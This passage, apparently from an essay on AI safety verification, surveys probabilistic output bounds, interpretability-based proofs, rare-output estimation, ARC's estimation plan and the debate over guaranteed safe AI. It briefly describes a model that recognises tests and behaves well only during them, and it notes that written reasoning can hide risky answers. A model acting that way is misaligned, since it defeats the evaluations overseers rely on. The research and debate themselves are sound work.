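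The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For prompts likely to elicit toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens, the average bounds for one model put the share of non-toxic replies between 68.4% and 90.8%. The tests also count a prompt as "safe" if at least 90% of the probability goes to acceptable replies, which is far too lenient for catastrophes. A stricter standard can quickly require much more computation. If a model had only two options at each of 32 steps, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a verifier would have to check about 810 million replies to leave at most one part in a million of the probability unresolved.

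The method is more useful for exposing problems. In one experiment, the developers sampled the reasoning that two models wrote before answering. When the reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone judging the models by their reasoning alone would have missed this risk.

Bounded model checking also explores the tree, but leaves part of it out. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability or a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a single end state. An established model checker then calculates the exact probability that a property holds in the part that remains.

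With a share of 80% and five new tokens, the explored part may hold as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability, and less if the cap on the number of tokens applies. A result of zero therefore means only that the explored part contains no violation. A sound upper bound would require counting the end state as harmful, much as BEAVER does with the tokens it drops.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

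Both kinds of bound apply to one prompt at a time or to a random sample of prompts, but a proof that uses the weights can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding how a model works makes such proofs shorter. Their models were one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers.

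Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4. Checking every input takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. Suppose someone discovers that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. If we ignore position, attention scores depend only on pairs of numbers, and there are 4,096 pairs. A verifier can use these scores to bound how much attention the largest number receives, then check separately that the copying works. It has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

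Jason Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of the model. Their results suggest that more understanding makes proofs shorter, and that the tightness of a bound can indicate how faithful an explanation is. Each proof gives a lower limit on the model's average accuracy, which is weaker than a guarantee that it never fails. In the example, a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy would still allow about 17,000 wrong answers.

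The main obstacle is compounding structureless errors. Weights never match an explanation exactly, and the leftover differences often have no visible pattern. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 such differences, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If they are random, their total is typically about 1, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for 100, and later steps can multiply the excess.

Follow-up work has also used small models. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied one-hidden-layer networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to compare explanations of a model. For now, this seems a more realistic use than certifying large models.

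Jason Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that the structureless errors are typical rather than worst-case, which would give an estimate instead of a proof.

### Estimating rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ARC researchers Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often small transformers give a particular token the highest score. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

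Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then weighting the results to correct for the change. Suppose a trigger that causes the output appears in one input in a million. A researcher could sample inputs so that the trigger appears in half of them, and give each hit a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. Out of 1,000 samples, about 500 would be hits, and the estimate would be 500 × 0.000002/1,000, which is one in a million. This works only if a search can find inputs that cause the output, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary adversary.

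The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such input. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's final activations into two components and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first component from any sample with the second from any other, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that produce the token.

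Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation at all three model sizes tested (one, two and four layers). Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation, and give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but 2⁻²⁵⁶ is an obvious estimate of that output's probability.

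However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the method ensures only that the components are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. Suppose two components are each 1 or −1 at random, but a rare trigger, present in one input in 100, multiplies both by 10. They are uncorrelated, and both equal 10 in one input in 400. An estimator that assumed independence would give one in 40,000, 100 times too low.

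The experiments were also far simpler than the real problem. The models' input tokens were independent, and a developer worried about a particular output token could block it. Wu and Hilton note that a formal definition of failure could be much richer, such as a second language model finding a bug in the first one's code.

### Why ARC does not insist on proof

In 2026, ARC described a longer-term plan in which researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the weights, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. The estimate should never rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour that has been checked.

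ARC illustrates this by estimating the average, over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. If 60 of 100 checked numbers give 1, sampling would put the average at 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from 0, treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones, and adds only what those 100 numbers contribute to the average. Its estimate is 20/2³⁰, which is much closer to the true average. Similarly, a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would gain little from passing 100 tests under this kind of estimator.

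The example also shows why one might not want to wait for a proof. Someone could guess that the average was near 0 long before they could prove it. The same is true of SHA-256, and a trained network may contain many regularities that nobody can prove.

ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some estimator that reads the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. It has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple feedforward networks with random Gaussian inputs. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random, and a network's algorithm could in principle be so well hidden that we could learn no more from its final weights than from its outputs, so ARC wants to watch the training. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it this way, so nobody can currently use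 the plan to judge a real model.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that powerful systems should come with quantitative guarantees. Its framework has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. One attraction is that people don't have to trust the AI, because it can propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, well-tested program can check the proof. Nobody then has to verify the network that wrote the plan, which avoids most of the difficulties with transformers.

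The usual objection is that the certificate is only as good as the world model and the specification. Supporters can reply that engineers also rely on models of bridges and aircraft, and that experts can inspect and criticise an explicit model. The model can also include uncertainty, and the certificate then limits the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Without a proof, the system can fall back on a simple action already known to be safe. But this reply is much weaker where no such action exists, or where refusing unproven plans would make the system nearly useless.

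Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such proofs can cover the harms people fear most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Nobody has a model that predicts how a new pathogen would affect a human body, or how a million people would react to a persuasive message. Even a perfect model would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

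A supporter could answer that a proof doesn't have to predict the harm if it can block a route to it. For example, proving that the software in a DNA synthesis machine accepts only sequences from an approved list requires no model of disease. This answer works for that machine, as long as nobody tampers with it and the list itself is safe. The proof doesn't cover a different machine, or a person who follows written instructions.

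Proofs therefore look most promising where an AI acts through a narrow channel whose effects people understand, such as advisories to a pilot or settings for a power grid. For a general assistant, the critics have the stronger case, because it can influence the world through anything it writes.
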